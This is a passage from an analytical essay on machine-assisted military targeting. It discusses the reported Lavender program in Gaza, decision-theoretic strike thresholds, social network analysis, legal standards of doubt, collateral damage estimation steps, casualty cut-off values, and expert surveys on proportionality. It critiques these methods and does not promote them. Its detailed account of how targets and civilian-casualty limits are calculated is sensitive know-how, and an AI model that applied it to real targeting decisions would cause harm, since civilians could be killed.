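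- **Size of the list.** At its peak the program marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior.
- **Errors.** About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people by hand and judged 90 per cent of them to be affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers act on the list without examining the underlying intelligence.
- **Review.** One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm from the voice that the target was male.

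Abraham also quotes from a book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit. Its examples of features that could raise a person's rating include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses often. The book describes a machine much like Lavender without naming it, so these may not be Lavender's actual features. Many civilians in wartime change phones and addresses for reasons unrelated to fighting.

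If the 10 per cent error rate is right, 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list were wrongly marked. The sources said these mistakes included police officers, relatives of militants, people who shared a name and nickname with a militant, and people who had acquired a militant's old phone. One officer said the most common mistake happened when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. The voice check could not catch that mistake because the new owner was also male.

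The 90 per cent is the share of marked people whom analysts judged to be affiliated with Hamas, a looser category than membership of its military wing, and the analysts may have relied on much the same intelligence as the program. The figure applied to the threshold in force at the time of the check. One officer said that the army attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets, and that a broader definition brought in police and civil defence workers. The error rate would then have been higher, but nobody seems to have repeated the check.

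A comparison with SKYNET shows how strongly the base rate affects such figures. If 3,700 of the roughly 2.27 million people in Gaza who weren't militants were on the list, the false-alarm rate was about 0.16 per cent, almost the same as SKYNET's 0.18 per cent. Yet the Gaza list would be 90 per cent correct and SKYNET's only 1 per cent, if Pakistan had 2,000 couriers, because militants would have been about 400 times more common in Gaza than couriers were in Pakistan. A program that tested well in Gaza could therefore fail in Pakistan even if the software stayed the same.

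The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects much of this account. In a statement reproduced in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and denied that it was a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It said its directives require analysts to check independently that each target is lawful. On its website, the IDF calls the claim that these tools select targets autonomously "completely false" and says they help analysts focus on relevant information.

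The two accounts are partly compatible, because the directives could require an independent examination while officers under pressure to produce targets spent 20 seconds on it. The military's denial that it predicts who is a terrorist is harder to reconcile with the other evidence. In February 2023, before the war, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200 gave a lecture about a tool for "finding new terrorists", which he said the army had first used in Gaza in 2021. He said his team ranked the results and set a threshold, though he insisted that people made the decisions. Human Rights Watch believes this was either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology.

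Outsiders still can't confirm the 37,000 names, the 90 per cent, the 20 seconds or how many people on the list the army attacked. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully test the claims unless the military opens its systems to inspection. Other press reports don't help much because they go back to the same six officers. Fortune (2024), for example, retold the investigation a day later, and +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the Guardian.

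### What a person's contacts can prove

Membership of a WhatsApp group is evidence of whom somebody knows. The NSA analysts deliberately left such links out of SKYNET and looked for strangers who used their phones in similar ways. Armed forces more often start with the links between people. In *social network analysis* (SNA), analysts draw each person as a node and join two nodes with a line if the people are related, call each other or travel together. A person's *degree centrality* is the number of lines connected to their node. *Betweenness centrality* is high for people who connect groups that would otherwise have little contact.

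*Social network analysis and counterterrorism* (Moncrieff, Kilibarda and Gaggioli, 2024) says that mapping people's connections played a critical part in finding Saddam Hussein in 2003. In Afghanistan, the paper says, the military tracked people who had spoken to suspected militants or visited places under drone surveillance, and the demand for quick strikes left no time to find out what the relationships were. It cites an American special operations officer who said that if his unit decided a man was bad, the people with him were bad too.

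Their legal objection is that network data don't bear on the criteria that make a person a lawful target, which are what a civilian is doing or what function a person performs in an armed group. Suppose a mechanic repairs most of the cars in a town near the rebels' warehouse. He has a high degree centrality because everyone calls him, and a high betweenness centrality because both rebels and shopkeepers do. On a chart he could look exactly like a commander. Removing him might even disrupt the rebels by leaving their cars unrepaired, but that wouldn't make him a fighter.

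Moncrieff and colleagues conclude that social network analysis is "fundamentally incompatible" with the rules on targeting, though they would use it to study how an armed group is organised and whether the fighting counts as an armed conflict. They are right that a person's centrality in a network cannot be a criterion for targeting, but their conclusion is too strong because contacts can be evidence of what a person does. If a man receives a call from the launcher crew ten minutes before every rocket attack, and from nobody else, the calls are good evidence of his function. Just Security sees no legal reason to treat computer analysis differently from an informant's report, which may also be wrong, and asks how much weight officers give the analysis.

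The paper warns that the weight given to people's associations could grow. Armed forces spend heavily on identifying targets and much less on confirming that people are civilians, so they accumulate evidence of guilt without collecting evidence of innocence. The standard could then shift from what people do to whom they know, without anyone having decided to change it.

### Deriving the threshold

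Suppose that an officer somehow has a reliable probability *p* that a man is a fighter. Decision theory offers a simple way to say how high *p* must be. Let *B* be the value of striking a real fighter, compared with holding fire, and let *C* be the cost of striking someone who isn't one. Then:

1. The expected benefit of the strike is *pB*.
2. The expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*.
3. The strike is worthwhile only if *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*.
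4. Rearranging gives *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

The threshold is 0.9 if killing a civilian by mistake is nine times as bad as killing a fighter is good, and 0.99 if it is 99 times as bad.

Rearranging the formula shows that a threshold of *t* implies that *C* is *t*/(1 − *t*) times *B*. At 80 per cent certainty, Vestner's example, one wrongful death therefore counts as much as four dead fighters. At 95 per cent the figure is 19, and at 51 per cent it is just over one. An army that chooses a threshold also sets this ratio, even if nobody discussed it.

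According to Abraham's source, officers lowered the threshold when they were short of targets. The formula makes this practice look especially bad. A lower threshold makes sense if fighters have become more dangerous, which raises *B*, but a shortage of targets does not make a fighter more dangerous or a civilian's life worth less.

Officers can easily apply the formula to the average probability for a whole list instead of the probability for each person. Suppose a program flags 1,000 men. For 800 of them the chance of being a fighter is 97 per cent, and for the other 200 it is 62 per cent. The list as a whole is 90 per cent correct, which seems to meet a threshold of 0.9, but each of the 200 falls far short. A sample check like the one the Lavender sources described gives only the average.

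The relevant probability is also that the bomb will hit a fighter, which depends only partly on the list of names. The name on the list must be correct, the phone under surveillance must still belong to that person, and the person must be in the building. If each of these is 90 per cent likely and the errors are independent, the chance that all three hold is only about 73 per cent. Human Rights Watch warns that neither a phone's identity nor its estimated location is reliable enough for a precise attack, because people in a war lose, share and replace their phones.

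A probability above the threshold isn't enough to justify striking at once, because the officer can often wait and look again. Suppose *p* = 0.95 and *C* = 9*B*. Striking at once has an expected value of 0.95*B* − 0.45*B*, or 0.5*B*. Suppose also that a further check would reveal the man's identity with certainty but give him one chance in ten of escaping. Checking first then has an expected value of 0.95 × 0.9 × *B*, or about 0.86*B*. Checking is better even though the probability already exceeds the threshold, and the legal duty to take precautions would suggest the same choice. The formula also leaves out bystanders, who may die whether or not the identification was correct.

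### The objection to pricing a wrongful death

The formula treats a civilian's death as justified if enough fighters are killed. Many people will feel that this is wrong whatever numbers are used. They would say that a civilian has a right not to be killed, and that a benefit to other people doesn't cancel that right.

A defender of the formula can reply that *C* can be as large as anyone likes. If a wrongful death is 9,999 times as bad as a correct strike is good, the threshold is 0.9999. But if *C* is infinite, no probability below 1 is ever enough. Soldiers are never completely certain, so anyone who holds that *C* is infinite must, to be consistent, oppose every attack on a person. Some pacifists accept that, but most people who object to the formula think a soldier may shoot at someone who looks very much like an enemy soldier.

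They can hold a more moderate view, that nobody may attack a person below some minimum level of certainty, whatever the benefit. This differs from the formula in its results as well as its language. Suppose a man has a 2 per cent chance of being the only person who can build a particular bomb, and stopping him would do 100 times as much good as killing an innocent man would do harm. The formula's threshold is then 1/101, about 1 per cent, so by that standard the strike should go ahead. The moderate view rules it out if the minimum is above 2 per cent. Somebody still has to choose the minimum, but it doesn't change with the value of the target.

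Another version of the objection is about the kind of evidence used. Legal philosophers discuss a prison yard in which 99 of 100 prisoners attack a guard while one stands aside, and nobody can tell which one. Any given prisoner is 99 per cent likely to be guilty, yet most people think a court shouldn't convict him on that alone. The figure would be the same for the innocent man, because it depends only on the group he was in. A high score based on someone's travel pattern seems open to the same objection.

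War complicates the comparison, since soldiers may lawfully attack enemy soldiers for belonging to a group, without asking what each has done. But a soldier in uniform has chosen clothing that identifies him as one. Just Security points out that the law of war also helps civilians protect themselves by making clear which actions and associations are dangerous. A farmer can keep away from rocket launchers, but he can't avoid travelling like a courier if he doesn't know how couriers travel, and the army has good reason to keep that secret.

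The objection is therefore strongest against using scores alone to choose whom to kill, and much weaker against using them to choose whom to investigate. A threshold is still needed, because evidence about an individual is uncertain too. An officer who can clearly see a man's face and the rifle he is carrying still has to decide whether that is enough to justify an attack.

### What law and policy say about doubt

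Neither treaties nor military policies contain anything like *C*/(*B* + *C*). They use words, and the words differ in what they demand.

| Source | Wording or substance |
|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, 1977 | "In case of doubt", treat the person as a civilian |
| Britain's statement on joining the Protocol, 1998 | The rule applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the information |
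| US law of war manual before July 2023 | No legal presumption of civilian status exists |
| US law of war manual from July 2023 | Presume that people are protected unless the information available indicates that they are military objectives |
| American rules of engagement in Iraq | "Reasonable certainty" that the target is a legitimate military target |
| US presidential guidance on strikes outside active war zones, 2013 | "Near certainty" that the target is present and that no civilians will be hurt |

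States have not read "doubt" in the Protocol to mean any doubt at all, which would set the threshold at 100 per cent and make almost every attack on a person unlawful. According to Just Security, the ICRC concludes from states' objections that an attacker must assess carefully whether there are "sufficient indications to warrant an attack". Melzer's guidance for the ICRC adds that the certainty required depends on the intelligence available, the urgency of the situation and the harm that a wrong decision could do to either side. This last factor comes close to weighing *B* against *C*, though Melzer attaches no numbers.

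Until July 2023, the American manual said that commanders had no duty to presume that a person was a civilian, because such a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows. The Defense Department then reversed this and required the presumption. The change matters most when there is little information. Under the old text, an officer who knew only that a man was near a suspect had to act in good faith on that fact. Now the officer must presume the man is protected unless there is information that indicates otherwise.

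This presumption makes civilian status the default, but the new manual doesn't set how strongly the information must indicate that someone is a fighter. Two officers could therefore accept the presumption and still disagree about how to treat a man with a 70 per cent chance of being one. The presumption does mean that a program should count people with missing data as civilians, and not fill in the data with whatever is typical of men in the area.

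The US government has never published numbers for "reasonable certainty" or "near certainty". General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded American forces in the region, said his forces had carried out the mistaken Kabul strike of August 2021 under the standard of reasonable certainty. The two hostages died in 2015 in a strike for which officials had claimed near certainty after hundreds of hours of surveillance. One failure doesn't disprove a claim of 95 or even 99 per cent certainty. Testing such a claim would mean counting the mistakes among all the strikes made under it, and the public record doesn't allow that.

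The presidential standard is also a policy, so a president can change it. President Biden renewed the requirement of near certainty in 2022, and CBS News reported in February 2025 that President Trump had relaxed the limits on strikes outside war zones. The law of war did not change either time.

### What analysts mean by "likely"

Before an officer can apply a threshold, somebody has to report how likely it is that the man is a fighter, and intelligence analysts usually do this in words. In 1951 American analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who ran the estimate, had meant odds of about 65 to 35. He asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant by it, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

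Intelligence services have since published scales that tie words to numbers, but the scales differ. "Likely" covers 55 to 80 per cent in the American standard, 55 to 75 in the British one and 60 to 90 in NATO's. Under the threshold formula, a man who is 60 per cent likely to be a fighter may be a lawful-looking target only for an army that values a wrongful death at no more than one and a half dead fighters. At 90 per cent, he may be one even for an army that values a wrongful death at nearly nine.

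Analysts apply the words inconsistently even with a scale to guide them. *Communicating Uncertainty in National Security Intelligence* (2023), by Daniel Irwin and David Mandel, reports two experiments with 481 and 624 participants, including 41 intelligence analysts who used such words at work. Participants translated "likely" and "unlikely" into a best estimate, a lowest value and a highest value, with other tasks in between. About a quarter of the analysts and more than half of the others gave contradictory answers, such as a best estimate above their own highest value. The figure for analysts is rough because there were only 41 of them.

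Irwin and Mandel also found that both groups confused probability with confidence. If an analyst says there is a 70 per cent chance that a man is a fighter, that figure is the probability, while confidence describes how good the evidence behind it is, such as whether it comes from three independent sources or one intercepted call. An analyst can therefore have high confidence in a low probability. Participants tended to take "high confidence" to mean that the event was more probable, so a careful statement about the quality of the evidence could lead a reader to conclude that a threshold had been met when it hadn't.

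Most participants thought numbers were more informative than words, although the analysts were about evenly split on which they preferred. Numbers would remove the ambiguity in "likely", but a program that displays "fighter, 87 per cent" does not show how reliable that figure is. It looks the same whether the program has learned from thousands of similar men or from seven phones.

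## How many civilian deaths are excessive

An officer may be certain that a man is a fighter but also know that he is at home with his wife and children, and that another family lives upstairs. The proportionality rule requires the officer to decide whether the families' deaths would be excessive in relation to the military advantage of killing him. Armed forces have long put numbers on parts of this decision, but only some of those parts have a correct answer.

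### What planners can estimate and what they have to value

Suppose the coalition is sure that the warehouse near the port holds rockets. Planners still have to estimate how many people are in the houses across the street, how far the blast will reach and how likely the bomb is to miss. These are questions of fact. The estimates may be wrong, but troops who later take the town could find out by how much.

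Working out the expected harm from an attack involves choices. An attack that is certain to kill ten people and an attack with a one in ten chance of killing 100 both kill ten on average, but a commander may reasonably refuse the second. The rule also covers injuries and damage to civilian property, and no measurement shows how many ruined homes are as bad as one death. Experts at an ICRC meeting discussed illness and mental harm as further types.

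| Part of the rule | What planners can estimate | What somebody has to value |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | Who is there, how far the blast reaches, the chance of a miss | Injuries and ruined homes compared with deaths; a small risk of a disaster |
| Anticipated advantage | Whether the rockets are there, how many quiet days would follow | How much a quiet port matters to the campaign |
| "Excessive" | Nothing | How much harm the advantage is worth |

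The rule can be written as *H* ≤ *kA*, where *H* is the expected harm, *A* is the military advantage and *k* is the amount of harm one unit of advantage can justify. The political scientist Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, quoted in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, calls *k* the "coefficient" and says nobody can state what it should be.

Even after converting the advantage into lives, officers who agree on every fact can disagree about *k*. Suppose the rockets kill three dockers a day and the attack has an even chance of stopping them for ten days, so it would save 15 lives on average. One officer accepts up to 15 civilian deaths. Another accepts 20, because the treaty's word is "excessive", not "greater". A third accepts only five, because the families across the street have done nothing to endanger the dockers.

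### How planners estimate the deaths

The American method for forecasting civilian harm is called collateral damage estimation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) divides it into five levels. Analysts can stop as soon as a level shows that nothing civilian is at risk. For the warehouse, the levels would work roughly like this:

1. **Target validation and initial assessment.** Analysts confirm what the building is and look for homes, clinics and other civilian objects nearby.
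2. **General and target size assessment.** They measure the warehouse and check whether broad classes of weapon could hit it without reaching the houses.
3. **Weaponeering assessment.** They choose a particular bomb and look up its "collateral effects radius", the distance within which it could seriously harm people or property. The houses turn out to be inside it.
4. **Refined assessment.** They look for ways to reduce the harm, such as a smaller bomb, a fuse that delays the explosion until the bomb is inside the building, or a different direction of attack.
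5. **Casualty assessment.** If some houses are still within reach, they estimate how many people would be hurt or killed, using a worksheet and tables of population density.

At the last level, analysts mostly multiply the floor area within reach of the blast by the number of people per unit of area and the share of those people the blast is likely to harm. Suppose two houses of 300 square metres each are within reach, and the table gives two people per 100 square metres by day and five at night. If the analysts count everyone in the nearer house and a quarter of the people in the other, they estimate 7.5 casualties by day and almost 19 at night.

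The density table therefore affects the answer as much as the bomb does. The Joint Chiefs of Staff made regional commands responsible for keeping the tables current. They also limited the age of images used for an estimate to 90 days, or 180 if nothing suggests the area has changed. An image that meets this rule could still show a warehouse office as empty when refugees moved in ten weeks ago.

American forces still teach the method. A course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) lists the casualty worksheet and the tables of effects radii among its materials. France's centre for joint military doctrine, CICDE (2014), presents its own version as a tool to support decisions, not a framework to restrict them.

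### What the estimates miss

On 17 March 2017 an American aircraft dropped a bomb of about 500 pounds on a building in west Mosul, Iraq, to kill two snipers on the second floor. The bomb set off explosives that ISIS had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. According to the trade newspaper Defense Daily, bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days. The general who approved the strike didn't know civilians were inside, and the investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known.

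Such estimates generally leave out secondary explosions, because planners seldom know what is stored in a building. They also tend to miss passers-by, and people who die weeks later because the attack cut off their water or electricity. Larry Lewis, who co-wrote a study of civilian casualties for the US military in 2010, told Defense Daily that unexpected deaths in strikes on buildings were a systematic problem.

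An armed force could correct such mistakes by comparing its forecasts with what happened. Marc Garlasco, who helped choose targets for the Pentagon in 2003, said his team had used old Iraqi census figures and that nobody checked the predicted deaths against the actual ones. The Pentagon replied that statistics on how well a particular tool worked were generally not practical, because so many other things affect civilian casualties. Lewis strongly disagreed with the Pentagon. If Lewis and Garlasco are right, the people making the estimates don't get the feedback that Kahneman and Klein think is necessary before anyone should trust their intuitions.

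### Casualty cut-off values

For years American commanders compared the estimated number of civilian deaths from a strike with a *non-combatant casualty cut-off value*. If the estimate was higher, the commander had to ask a higher authority for approval. A former official told BuzzFeed News that the expected number of deaths determined how senior the approving officer had to be (*This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill*). The value limited what a commander could approve alone, but didn't define which attacks were excessive.

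According to Defense Daily's history, American forces adopted numerical limits within months of October 2001 and applied one in Iraq in 2003. The name "non-combatant cut-off value" was in use by 2011, and the war against ISIS made it better known, which is why some accounts say the United States introduced the values in 2011 and others associate them with that war. The Pentagon removed them from its doctrine in 2018.

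| Campaign or target | Reported value |
|---|---|
| Invasion of Iraq, 2003 | 30 |
| Osama bin Laden | 30 |
| Low-level commanders | Usually 0 |
| Most targets during much of the Obama administration, until late 2016 | 0 |
| Afghanistan, early 2017 | 0 |

The figure for Afghanistan comes from McDonell (2017), who wrote that the numbers varied between regions for political reasons. In Afghanistan, civilian deaths damaged relations with an allied government. The numbers also depended on the target's value. Michel Paradis, a human rights lawyer, told New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) that one or two deaths might be acceptable for an al-Qaeda member plotting an attack, and more for bin Laden.

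Peter Gersten, a retired American officer, gave Defense Daily an account of how the limits began. On 7 October 2001 a drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar getting into a car. The air commander wanted to strike, but a military lawyer in Florida objected that the four people around Omar might be civilians. Gersten was sure they were bodyguards. Omar drove away, and American forces never caught him. A few months later the regional command held a conference to agree on limits in advance, so that a commander with a limit of six could attack a target with four civilians nearby without arguing with the lawyers.

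On this account, the limits required scrutiny of strikes above the number but also freed commanders from scrutiny below it. Even above the limit, the scrutiny may not have been strict. The New York Times reported in 2003 that commanders had sent the Secretary of Defense more than 50 proposed strikes above the limit in Iraq, and that he had approved them all. Gersten said that when he woke General Lloyd Austin at night during the war against ISIS to ask for a limit of 15, Austin told him every time to do what he thought best. No request was refused in either story, though the officers may have proposed only strong cases.

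The Pentagon said it dropped the values because it hadn't found them "effective or useful". It kept the practice of sending some decisions upwards.

### The allowances reported for Gaza

The Israeli officers who described Lavender also told Abraham that in the first weeks of the war the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on one junior militant. They said it several times approved more than 100 in an attack on a senior commander.

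The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an Israeli order on the first day of the Gaza war let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in each strike on a wide range of targets. Before the war, officers could approve many strikes only if they expected no civilian harm. The army also set a limit of 500 endangered civilians a day, but lifted it after two days. The newspaper said the army tightened some of the rules in November 2023.

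The Israeli military told the newspaper that its rules had changed after 7 October 2023 but remained lawful. In its statement on Lavender, it said that it assesses the expected harm of each strike and doesn't attack when that harm is excessive. That could be true even if the allowances existed, since an officer could refuse a strike that was within the limit. But an officer who expected 19 deaths wouldn't have needed anyone else's approval. Raising such a limit lets junior officers make decisions that senior ones used to make.

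Whether a strike falls within an allowance also depends on how the army estimates the number of people present. Abraham's sources said that the army sometimes calculated how many people were in a house from the share of residents who had left the neighbourhood. If half had left, a house with ten residents counted as five people, so a block with 30 residents would count as 15 and fall within an allowance of 20. But relatives often leave or stay together, so if one extended family owned the block, the real number might well be zero or 30.

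A limit on civilian deaths per strike doesn't limit the total. Fifteen deaths for each of the 37,000 people on Lavender's list would come to 555,000, almost a quarter of Gaza's population. No source says the army planned this, but a commander who accepts 15 deaths for one junior militant couldn't apply the same ratio to all of them without reaching a total that hardly anyone would defend. The law has a similar gap, because it mainly assesses attacks one at a time.

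### Asking experts for a number

If specialists agreed on roughly how much civilian harm is excessive, an armed force could program their answer into a machine. In *Unreliable protection* (2020), Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues tested whether specialists agree. *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime*, a Hebrew report by Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019), gives the results in detail.

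The participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. Each read about two attacks in a war between imaginary countries, one on the enemy's main headquarters and one on a fairly small air base. The descriptions said that the same advantage could not be gained with less harm.

Participants first said whether the target was legitimate. Those who thought it was could then forbid any civilian deaths, permit almost any number, name a maximum or say they couldn't give a reasoned answer. Statman and colleagues asked them to ignore injuries and property damage.

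Because no experiment can show which maximum is correct, the researchers looked for three signs of reliable judgement: agreement with other experts, sensitivity to the value of the target, and resistance to irrelevant influences. They randomly varied the order of the two attacks and whether each was in the past or the future. Some participants also had to judge an attack that would kill 30 civilians before they gave their own limit. This was meant to test for *anchoring*, the tendency of people's answers to drift towards a number they have just seen.

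| | Academics | Officers | US public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters is a legitimate target | 91.1% | 97.4% | 73.9% |
| Air base is a legitimate target | 89.3% | 94.9% | 69.9% |
| **Headquarters:** median limit | 125 | 50 | 47.5 |
| Middle half of limits | 50–500 | 30–200 | 10–100 |
| Mean limit | 2,027 | 11,448 | 53,393 |
| **Air base:** median limit | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Middle half of limits | 15–100 | 20–100 | 12–100 |
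| Mean limit | 527 | 30,888 | 90,259 |

The limits in the table come only from participants who named a number. Academics and officers were much less likely than the public to choose "none" or "almost any number", so they seem to have understood that the rule requires a balance. On average, they permitted more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, while the public's answers did not differ reliably between the two targets.

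But the experts didn't agree on the limits. If an attack on the headquarters would kill 100 civilians, an officer with a limit of 200 would approve it and one with a limit of 30 would call it unlawful. About half of the officers who named a number gave a limit of 30 or lower, or 200 or higher. The answers didn't vary substantially with the officers' combat experience or the academics' discipline.

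American academics and officers gave higher limits than the other academics and the Israeli officers, and disagreed more among themselves. For the headquarters, the middle half of the limits spanned more than 900 deaths in both American groups, compared with 115 among the other academics and 83 among the Israeli officers. Statman and colleagues counted a group as fairly reliable if this span was no larger than its median. No group met that test for either target. The spans ranged from 1.15 times the median, for the non-American academics on the headquarters, to 5.43 times, for the American officers.

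The anchor affected the academics and the public, and the order of the attacks also affected the academics. Neither effect appeared among the officers, but this doesn't prove that officers are immune, because dividing 234 people among six versions of an experiment leaves small groups. In earlier experiments with officers and defence civilians, Roblyer (2009) found that support for an attack rose with the value of the target and fell with the expected deaths, as the law requires. In some cases, support also depended on whether participants thought they were winning or losing the war.

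### Why the experts disagreed

In a reply printed with the Hebrew report, the Israeli jurist Mordechai Kremnitzer offers three explanations for the disagreement: the rule is vague, people have conflicting moral intuitions, and participants may have estimated the advantage differently. Each participant gave only *H*, so an officer who answers 200 may have a high *k*, or may think that destroying the headquarters would end the war. The experiment doesn't separate the two, so some of the disagreement may concern military facts that more information could settle.

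Asking for a bare number may also make people look less capable than they are. Just Security's *Surveying Proportionality* criticises similar public surveys for presenting hypothetical strikes without mentioning the word "excessive". In *Attitudes Toward the Use of Force*, 3,000 Americans judged wars and attacks whose features varied, and their preferences broadly followed the law, such as preferring attacks on military targets. People may be better at comparing two attacks than at naming a maximum number of civilian deaths for one.

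Amichai Cohen, another Israeli jurist, concludes that the rule was never meant to produce a number. He thinks it protects civilians mainly by requiring commanders to gather intelligence, plan carefully, give warnings, leave the decision to whoever knows most about the likely effects, and investigate afterwards. He says the few people international courts have convicted of breaking the rule had failed to take precautions, and no court has convicted anyone merely for accepting too many deaths.

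A strength of Cohen's proposal is that people can check whether a commander gave a warning. But a commander who has taken every precaution and still expects 80 deaths has to decide whether to attack. Kremnitzer's suggestion helps more at that point, because it has the commander ask how many deaths among his own country's civilians he would accept if the enemy gained the same military advantage. This corrects for partiality, though two impartial people could still give different answers.

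*In Bello Proportionality* (2022), by the same researchers, argues that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance. It suggests approaching proportionality through virtue ethics instead, the branch of moral philosophy that judges conduct by the character it expresses. A reviewer would then ask whether the commander took the civilians' lives as seriously as a decent and courageous officer would. This test fits the legal standard of the reasonable commander, but it gives a programmer nothing to calculate and doesn't narrow the range of answers much, because the officers who said 30 and 200 may be equally conscientious.

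### What a machine would learn from the answers

If engineers trained a program on the officers' limits anyway, they would have to choose how to penalise its errors. If the penalty is the square of the error, a common choice, the best prediction is the mean. The program's limit would then be 11,448 deaths for the headquarters and 30,888 for the small air base, because a few officers gave enormous numbers. If the penalty is the size of the error, the best prediction is the median, and the limit would be 50 deaths for either target.

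Nobody would use the program that permitted 30,888 deaths, but rejecting it requires a judgement that isn't in the data. The engineers would also have to decide what to do with officers who forbade all deaths or permitted almost any number. Leaving them out, as the table does, removes the people with the strongest views. The American officers' results imply a median of a little over 170 deaths for the headquarters. A program trained only on those officers would permit more than three times as many deaths there as one trained on both armies.

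Researchers could check Goldberg's formulas against the patients' diagnoses, but nobody could show that this program's answers were closer to the truth than the officers' own. An officer who saw the program's "50" on a screen also wouldn't know that a quarter of the officers whose answers it was based on had said 30 or less and another quarter had said 200 or more.

The program could instead display the spread of the officers' answers. For the air base, it could report that five expected civilian deaths is within the limit that at least three-quarters of these officers named, that 500 is far outside it, and that the officers disagree about 60. This would show the disagreement accurately and might catch a gross mistake. It would help least with attacks in the middle range, where Statman and colleagues think most real attacks fall. It would also apply only to an air base in an imaginary war,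 since a program can't learn from two scenarios how to value a warehouse full of rockets.

### Dorsey's case against numbers

Many lawyers would say that nobody should train such a program in the first place. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, argues that software can displace the judgement the law requires even if an officer still approves every strike. Her argument goes roughly like this:

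1. Proportionality requires a commander to weigh the circumstances of each attack in good faith.
2. Armed forces turn parts of that judgement into casualty estimates and cut-off values, which are quick to use and look objective.
3. The numbers then influence the judgement. A commander may start from the cut-off value and adjust too little, or give less weight to harm that the estimate doesn't count.
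4. Decision-support systems produce more of these numbers at greater speed, which leaves less time to question them.
5. Commanders may therefore end up endorsing calculations instead of weighing the attack themselves.

She calls this mistake the *quantification fallacy*, the belief that measurable inputs and outputs can capture the moral and legal complexity of war. Her example is the Hamlet Evaluation System, which American forces used in the Vietnam War from 1967. Every month, advisers graded thousands of South Vietnamese hamlets on matters such as enemy activity and government control, and a computer combined the grades into national totals. Some advisers guessed, and others reported more progress than they had seen. At the end of 1967, the system rated about two-thirds of the population as living in relatively secure areas. A few weeks later, communist forces attacked towns and cities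 across the country in the Tet Offensive.

The precedent fits casualty estimation well. In both cases someone in the field makes an uncertain judgement, such as how many people live in a house, and a general later sees only a figure, without the doubts. But the hamlet grades measured control of territory and set no limit on civilian deaths, so they are weaker evidence about cut-off values. Bad reporting also caused many of the problems, and advisers could have exaggerated just as easily in prose.

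The evidence for step 3 is mixed. In the Statman experiment, the figure of 30 influenced academics and the public, but the researchers found no effect on officers, the people Dorsey worries about. Gersten's story supports her better, because the commanders he describes wanted a number so that "six allowed, four present" would end the discussion.

A cut-off value can also lead officers to neglect the duty to take precautions. Suppose the cut-off is ten and a strike on a sentry post would probably kill eight civilians. An aircraft with a smaller bomb could arrive in an hour and reduce that to two. Eight is below the cut-off, so the first strike needs no higher approval and a hurried officer may go ahead. The law requires the officer to wait if waiting is feasible, whatever the cut-off.

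### The case for stating a number

Without the number, commanders would still judge proportion differently. The officers in the experiment had no official limit, and their own limits for one headquarters varied so widely that a civilian's chance of surviving could depend on who was on duty. A written limit at least keeps a headquarters' tolerance for civilian deaths the same from day to day and lets superiors see it.

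People can also challenge a specific limit. Officers disclosed Israel's reported allowance of 15 or 20 deaths, so critics could dispute it. If an army says only that its strikes are "not excessive", outsiders have much less to examine. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that cut-off values forced commanders to discuss civilian casualties before a campaign. Chris Woods, the director of the monitoring group Airwars, said that lower values led to better outcomes for civilians. He may be right, but armed forces probably set low values in campaigns where they are already more careful or the fighting is less intense, which may explain some of the improvement.

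This defence works only if somebody can see the limit and check whether strikes stay within it. Armed forces usually keep their limits secret, and if nobody compares predicted deaths with actual ones, a strict limit of five may permit strikes that kill 50. Dorsey's opponents therefore need better estimates as much as they need numerical limits. Dorsey needs better estimates too, because a commander who expects eight deaths can't sensibly judge whether they are excessive if the strike will actually kill 30.

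The level of the cut-off matters at least as much as having one. A cut-off of zero adds human judgement because a senior officer has to consider every strike that is likely to kill a civilian, while a cut-off of 20 removes that second opinion from most strikes. The retired American general David Deptula objects that zero goes far beyond what the law requires and gives an enemy such as ISIS more time to commit atrocities. The delay would be a particular problem for an armed force that uses AI to find targets quickly. American forces bombed 2,000 targets in Iran in 96 hours. If a quarter of those strikes had been expected to kill a civilian, a cut-off of zero would have sent senior officers a case every 11 or 12 minutes.

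## Judgements that resist being turned into rules

Engineers can't write a rule for how many civilian deaths are excessive because people disagree about the answer. Other wartime judgements, such as whether an aircraft was an airliner or whether a soldier was surrendering, have answers that nearly everyone accepts once they know the facts. Some of these are still hard to write as rules, for at least five reasons. Engineers usually propose more data, better sensors or a cautious default, but each helps with only some of these problems.

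### Tasks that suit a rule

Machines already handle some attack decisions well. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on American warships, has an automatic wartime mode in which it fires at anything that approaches with a certain speed, altitude and radar signature. *Army of None* (Scharre, 2018) counts at least 30 countries with similar air-defence systems. *Hands on the Trigger* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) gives another example, the Harpy, an Israeli drone that can search hundreds of kilometres for enemy radars and attack the ones it finds.

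A few measurements are enough to identify a missile heading for a ship. The same measurements work everywhere, because no civilian aircraft flies just above the waves towards a warship at twice the speed of sound. The enemy can't easily disguise the missile, since slowing it to an airliner's speed would make it easier to hit. Navies can practise against test missiles, and the crew will always want to stop the missile.

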